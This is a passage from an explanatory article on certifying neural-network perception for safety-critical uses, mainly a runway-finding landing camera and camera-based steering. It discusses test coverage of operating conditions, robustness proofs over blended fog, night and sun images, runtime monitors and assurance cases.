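4. Where the network fails, collect more data and retrain it, or remove the region from the ODD. Retraining can change the weights' effect everywhere, so the team has to check all the regions again.
5. Monitor the boundary of the ODD in operation.

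The requirement applies to each region because errors in a bad region tend to occur consecutively, so the landing software cannot reject them as isolated jumps.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find the four corners of a runway. The median error was 1.9 pixels, but a long tail of large errors raised the mean to 4.4 pixels. The researchers attribute the tail to runways that were heavily obscured or partly outside the picture. About half the images had errors above 1.9 pixels, and the researchers warn that errors above two pixels can throw the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

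Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, came closer to mapping where a network fails. They trained a small detector to draw a box around the runway, tested it on 2,212 synthetic images and then altered those images in five ways. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely.

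| Alteration | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Defocus blur | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
| Brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the unaltered images, so it would fail the invented requirement everywhere. The table is still useful for deciding what to do next, because it shows that noise and blur, which a better camera might reduce, lower the detector's accuracy much more here than fog does.

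### Combinations of conditions

The number of regions grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five levels each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in one combination is below 5%, the team needs at least 59 independent images, and the network must get all of them right. Testing every combination this way would take about 576 million images in total.

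EASA suggests a much more manageable approach. Under its objective LM-16, the applicant should confirm that verification of the trained model is complete, and the anticipated means of compliance include evaluating performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". Ten parameters with five levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, so there are only 1,125 pairs of values to cover. One test condition sets all ten parameters and covers 45 of these pairs. The team therefore needs at least 25 test conditions, and a few dozen are enough. The quoted wording does not specify how many levels each parameter should have.

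However, a fault that needs three conditions at once can escape. Suppose low sun glares off a wet runway and haze hides the edges that the network would otherwise use. These four tests cover every pair of values for the three parameters:

| Test | Sun | Surface | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Dry | Clear |
| 2 | High | Wet | Hazy |
| 3 | Low | Dry | Hazy |
| 4 | Low | Wet | Clear |

None of them combines low sun, a wet surface and haze, so the network could pass all four and fail whenever the three coincide.

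With ten parameters, there are 15,000 triples of values, and one test condition covers 120. Forty conditions cover at most 4,800 triples, or 32%, so the tests would miss most faults that require three specific values together. Covering every triple takes at least 125 conditions. That is feasible with simulated images, but a team that relies on real flights might wait years for the right weather.

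Averaging can hide the same fault even when the team has images of it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that low sun, a wet runway and haze each occur independently on 4% of approaches, and that the network is wrong on 80% of images with all three conditions and 1% of the rest.

| Images evaluated together | Share of approaches | Images wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.0% |
| Haze | 4% | 1.1% |
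| Haze and a wet runway | 0.16% | 4.2% |
| Haze, a wet runway and low sun | 0.0064% | 80% |

Every pair of conditions meets the 5% requirement. A representative sample of 10,000 approaches would more likely than not contain none with all three conditions, but an airline that flies 500,000 approaches a year would encounter all three together about 32 times.

Objective DM-08 is a further EASA safeguard alongside LM-16. It asks the applicant to confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness, and to reassess the ODD itself. But the word "necessary" leaves the applicant to decide how many conditions to combine, and this decision matters more than the number of pairs covered.

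A test from Valentin's thesis can help with that decision. The team leaves some combinations of conditions out of the training data, but keeps each condition in other combinations, and then measures the network's accuracy on the omitted ones. If the accuracy hardly falls, the network probably handles new mixtures of familiar conditions. If it falls sharply, testing pairs is not enough.

### Proofs across a range of conditions

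Even a complete test grid leaves the conditions between its levels untested. A proof can cover those conditions if engineers can describe them as a set of images. Most robustness proofs cover only images that differ slightly from one original, which excludes ordinary fog. In *Testing Between the Test Cases* (September 2026), Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher tried a set based on driving conditions.

They used CARLA, a driving simulator, and networks that steer a car directly from a camera image. At each point along a road, they captured a clear image and another from exactly the same position in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined every intermediate condition as a blend:

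x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_degraded − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

The verifier now has one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of pixels. The researchers divided the range of s into 16 parts and used linear relaxation to bound the steering for each. They did this at points along the whole road (133 on one route) and allowed s to differ from point to point.

To decide how much steering error is safe, they used a simple model of a car. The car had 0.668 metres to spare on either side. A steering error Δ (in radians) that lasts T seconds moves it sideways by

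v²T²Δ / (2L)

where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. At 20 mph and with T = 1.85 seconds, the limit is about 0.84°. The proof succeeds if the average steering error along the road cannot exceed this limit for any choice of strengths.

The researchers verified four networks, each with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs. For each road, they had trained one network on clear images only and one on all the conditions.

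| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear training | Stayed in lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, mixed training | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved |
| City road, clear training | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| City road, mixed training | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, proved |

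The proof succeeded in five of the twelve cases, and in none of the five where the car left its lane. The proof results matched the driving in every highway case, but the researchers had chosen T from the highway laps. The city road is therefore the fairer test, and there the results matched in four of six cases.

The two disagreements were in fog and at night, where the verifier found patterns of strengths that pushed the average error 18% and 21% over the limit. In these patterns, the fog or darkness varies from point to point in whatever way increases the error most. Real fog is patchy, but it doesn't vary in this worst-case way, so the set contains conditions that no car will meet.

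Ghalan and colleagues emphasise a different result, concluding that the failure lay between the test cases. For the city network with clear training, the average error in fog was 69% of the limit at full strength but 101% at 41% strength. In low sun, it was 37% at full strength and 187% at 60% strength. Both cases would have passed a calculation at full strength alone.

This shows that the worst strength can lie in the middle, but it doesn't explain why the car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated error was well within the limit. Perhaps errors to the left and right cancelled out in the average, or the car drifted to positions that the captured images didn't cover. Whatever the reason, the car can leave its lane at a strength where the road satisfies the averaged criterion. The successful proofs are therefore evidence about steering error, and judging whether the car drives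 safely still depends on test laps.

The blends are also only approximate. If full-strength fog lets through 90% of the light from a nearby marking and 30% from a distant one, fog of half the density would let through about 95% and 55%. A half-strength blend gives 95% and 65%, so the distant marking is easier to see than it should be. The approximation is worse for night, because a blend of a sunny road and a road lit by headlights doesn't look like dusk. The researchers left out rain because CARLA draws it with a random element that two images cannot represent.

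Still, the method covers a continuous range of recognisable conditions in a few minutes of computing, which a box of pixel changes cannot do. It also helped to identify a combination that may not be worth keeping in the ODD, fog on the city road. The researchers trained sixteen more networks for that road, and none passed a stricter driving test. Every network that reached the fog laps failed there. The researchers suspect that the cause is the road, which has much tighter bends than the highway. If retraining keeps failing, a team has to exclude that combination from the ODD.

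### Monitors at the boundary

A monitor may miss some images from an excluded region. Suppose haze is outside the ODD but occurs on 10% of approaches. If the monitor misses 20% of hazy images and the network is wrong on 40% of them, then haze leads to errors without a warning on 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8% of all images. The safety analysis must also set a limit on this figure.

Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of runtime monitor and built a simple version of each for their runway detector.

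- An ODD monitor checks whether measured conditions are within the specified ranges. Theirs used the aircraft's position and attitude, with limits such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. Theirs measured each image's brightness, saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges, and rejected extreme values.
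- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network itself is failing. Theirs recorded the values in the detector's last internal layer for correct detections, drew boxes around them and rejected anything outside the boxes.

The table gives the results on the unaltered test images. The last column follows from the published figures.

| Monitors | Wrong images missed | Correct images rejected, as a share of all images | Error rate on accepted images |
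|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 77% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 80% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 80% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 52% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors catch about half of the errors, but they also reject so many images the network got right that the error rate on the remaining ones falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting images at random would leave it at 20.2%, and the first two monitors do little better than that. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability insufficient for safety-critical use.

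The out-of-distribution monitor did much better on some altered images than on others. It rejected every image with severe noise, and the detector was wrong on 81.6% of these. It also rejected 99.8% of images with mild noise, although the detector was right on most of them. With medium frosted-glass blur, it missed 85% of the errors, perhaps because this blur changes the four measured properties too little. The out-of-model-scope monitor missed 94% of the errors under severe noise. Noise disturbs the internal values this monitor relies on, so a team shouldn't count on it to catch errors on inputs that the earlier monitors should have stopped.

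Valentin's thesis discusses a related weakness, feature collapse, in which a network gives very different inputs almost the same internal values. A monitor that reads those values then cannot distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. One remedy is to set both a lower and an upper limit on how much the internal values change when the input changes. Engineers can build this two-sided Lipschitz bound into the layers. The thesis also suggests leaving part of the data out of training and checking that the network still separates it from the rest.

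Valentin and colleagues propose a monitor that people can inspect. They describe the internal values of their corner-finding network as combinations of 512 features. They call a feature "contentful" if it appears about equally often in images from four different sources. Threshold markings and tarmac edges produce such features, but the colours of one satellite service do not. The monitor accepts an image only if enough useful features are present, and 34 of the 512 were sufficient.

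The monitor scored a random good image higher than a random bad one 96% of the time (an AUROC of 0.96). If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this AUROC would miss about 20% of bad images when set to wrongly reject 5% of good ones. The bad images were easy to detect because the researchers had cropped them so that all four runway corners were outside the picture. The result shows that the monitor can usually detect whether there is a runway to find, but not that it can detect when the network has put the corners in the wrong place.

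The classification of features also has a gap. A feature that responds to roads could count as contentful, because a straight road beside the runway would appear in all four sources. Relying on contentful features also seems not to be enough for accuracy. A second network, trained without a pretrained starting point, relied on them about as much (80% against 82%) but had a mean error of 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4.

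### Confidence that depends on the conditions

A monitor that only accepts or rejects discards useful information, since a network may be reliable in light haze but unreliable in thick haze. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) instead calculate a confidence score from the current conditions. Their example is a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians.

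The researchers start with the hazard and draw a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can cause it. Failure to detect a pedestrian, for instance, can result from fog, darkness or high speed. These conditions become the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD). They then turn the tree into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that a computer can update when new information arrives. The Bayesian network also includes the neural network's uncertainty, which they estimate by running the neural network several times with random units switched off.

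For the runway camera, a very small version would work like this. Haze occurs 10% of the time, and a sensor reports it in 90% of hazy cases and, wrongly, in 5% of clear ones. The camera is wrong on 20% of images in haze and 1% in clear air. When the sensor reports haze, the probability of haze is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67

and the expected error rate is 0.67 × 20% + 0.33 × 1%, or about 14%. Without a report, it is about 1.2%. The system could withhold guidance whenever the expected rate exceeds 5%.

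The advantage of this approach is that its parameters come from an analysis of what could cause harm, which keeps the ODD and the safety analysis connected. However, experts typically supply the initial probabilities, so even a score that looks precise can be no more reliable than their guesses until data from simulation or operation replace them. The measure of training data completeness also needs careful interpretation because it divides the number of times relevant scenarios occur by the number of samples. A thousand copies of one rainy scene would therefore raise it as much as a thousand different scenes.

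### An assurance case for the runway camera

An assurance case brings such evidence together. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) defines it as a structured and auditable collection of arguments, supported by evidence, that a system meets requirements such as safety. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, divides the work into six stages and provides a template argument for each. Developers fill in each template with the evidence from that stage, and may have to return to an earlier stage if a check fails (*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, 2025).

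For the camera, the top claim might be that, within its ODD, the network is adequate to show the runway's position to a pilot who can also see the runway. The table sketches the supporting argument.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The landing system tolerates errors on up to 5% of images | Safety analysis, simulated landings with artificial errors | The software rejects isolated errors |
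| Requirements | A two-pixel limit in every region is strict enough | Calculated effect of corner errors on position | The runway's dimensions are correct |
| Data | The images cover every region | Counts for each combination of three conditions, checks of the labels | The ODD names every condition that matters |
| Learning | The test images did not influence the network | Training records, with each flight in only one data set | The records are complete |
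| Verification | The network meets the limit in every region | Error rates with confidence limits, proofs for sensor noise | The parameters capture what changes in the image |
| Deployment | The aircraft withholds guidance outside the ODD | Monitor trials, repeated checks on the aircraft's computer | The sensors can measure the parameters |

If any of these assumptions is false, the argument could fail even though all the evidence is correct. The two assumptions about the ODD are the weakest. The team can check some of the others by surveying the runways and inspecting the training records. It is harder to check whether the sensors can measure the parameters. Dario and colleagues specified clear daylight and no bad weather in their ODD, but their monitor could not check either condition because their data contained no weather information.

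### Conditions that nobody listed

A team can't prove that its list of operating conditions is complete, but it can look for signs that a condition is missing. Suppose one region contains 5,000 test images, 100 from each of fifty runways, and the network is wrong on 200 of them. The 4% error rate meets the requirement. If the errors were due to chance, each runway would have about four. If two runways account for all 200, the network fails on every image of those two, and the operational design domain (ODD) should specify whatever distinguishes them from the others.

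Some missing conditions only become obvious when someone tries to build the system. Valentin and colleagues found that 64% of the images in their collection came from airports with parallel runways, so a single image could show two or three. Nothing in the image, the weather or the light indicates which one the pilot intends to use, so for parallel runways the researchers had to paint a coloured mark in the corner of the image to identify it. An ODD that listed only visibility, sun and surface would have missed this condition, and the network could have accurately located a runway the pilot did not intend to use.

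Experience in service also helps. If the system completes 3,000 independent approaches without an unexplained failure, the rate of such failures is below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, provided someone would have noticed them. That may be enough for an aid that a pilot can ignore, but it is far from enough for automatic landing in fog.

Gaps in the list of conditions are more serious for neural networks than for conventional engineering. Engineers don't list every gust before certifying a wing either, but they know from physics that a wing which withstands one gust will also withstand a slightly weaker one. With a network, passing a harder test does not guarantee passing an easier one. On the highway, full strength was always the worst single strength for the steering networks, but the city network with clear training had its largest calculated errors at intermediate strengths of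 fog and low sun.

### Parameters that miss what changes in the image

A listed parameter may not fully describe the network's input. Two images taken at a visibility of 4,000 metres may look quite different if one shows haze and the other drizzle with drops on the lens. If the network works on the first but not the second, no single error rate applies to the whole region "visibility 3,000 to 5,000 metres".

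Before settling on blends, Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard physical formula for fog, whose only adjustable number describes the fog itself. It reproduced most of the variation in the simulator's foggy images (R² = 0.848), and an engineer comparing the pictures would probably have approved it. But the researchers abandoned the formula because its fog affected the networks far more strongly than the simulator's did. Simulated fog could also affect the networks differently from real fog, and all their results come from the simulator.

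In another example, the runway detector's ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude exactly, but the detector was wrong on 19.6% of the images inside the limits and about 22% of those outside. The limits describe a sensible approach to a runway, but they are almost no help in predicting where this detector works.

A team can test the assumption by collecting two sets of images with the same parameter values but different origins, such as a simulator and real flights, or two cameras. It then compares the network's errors on the two sets, because similar-looking images are not sufficient evidence. If the error rates differ by more than chance would explain, the team has to find the parameter that separates the sets. Until it does, the cautious choice is to judge the whole region by the higher of the two error rates.
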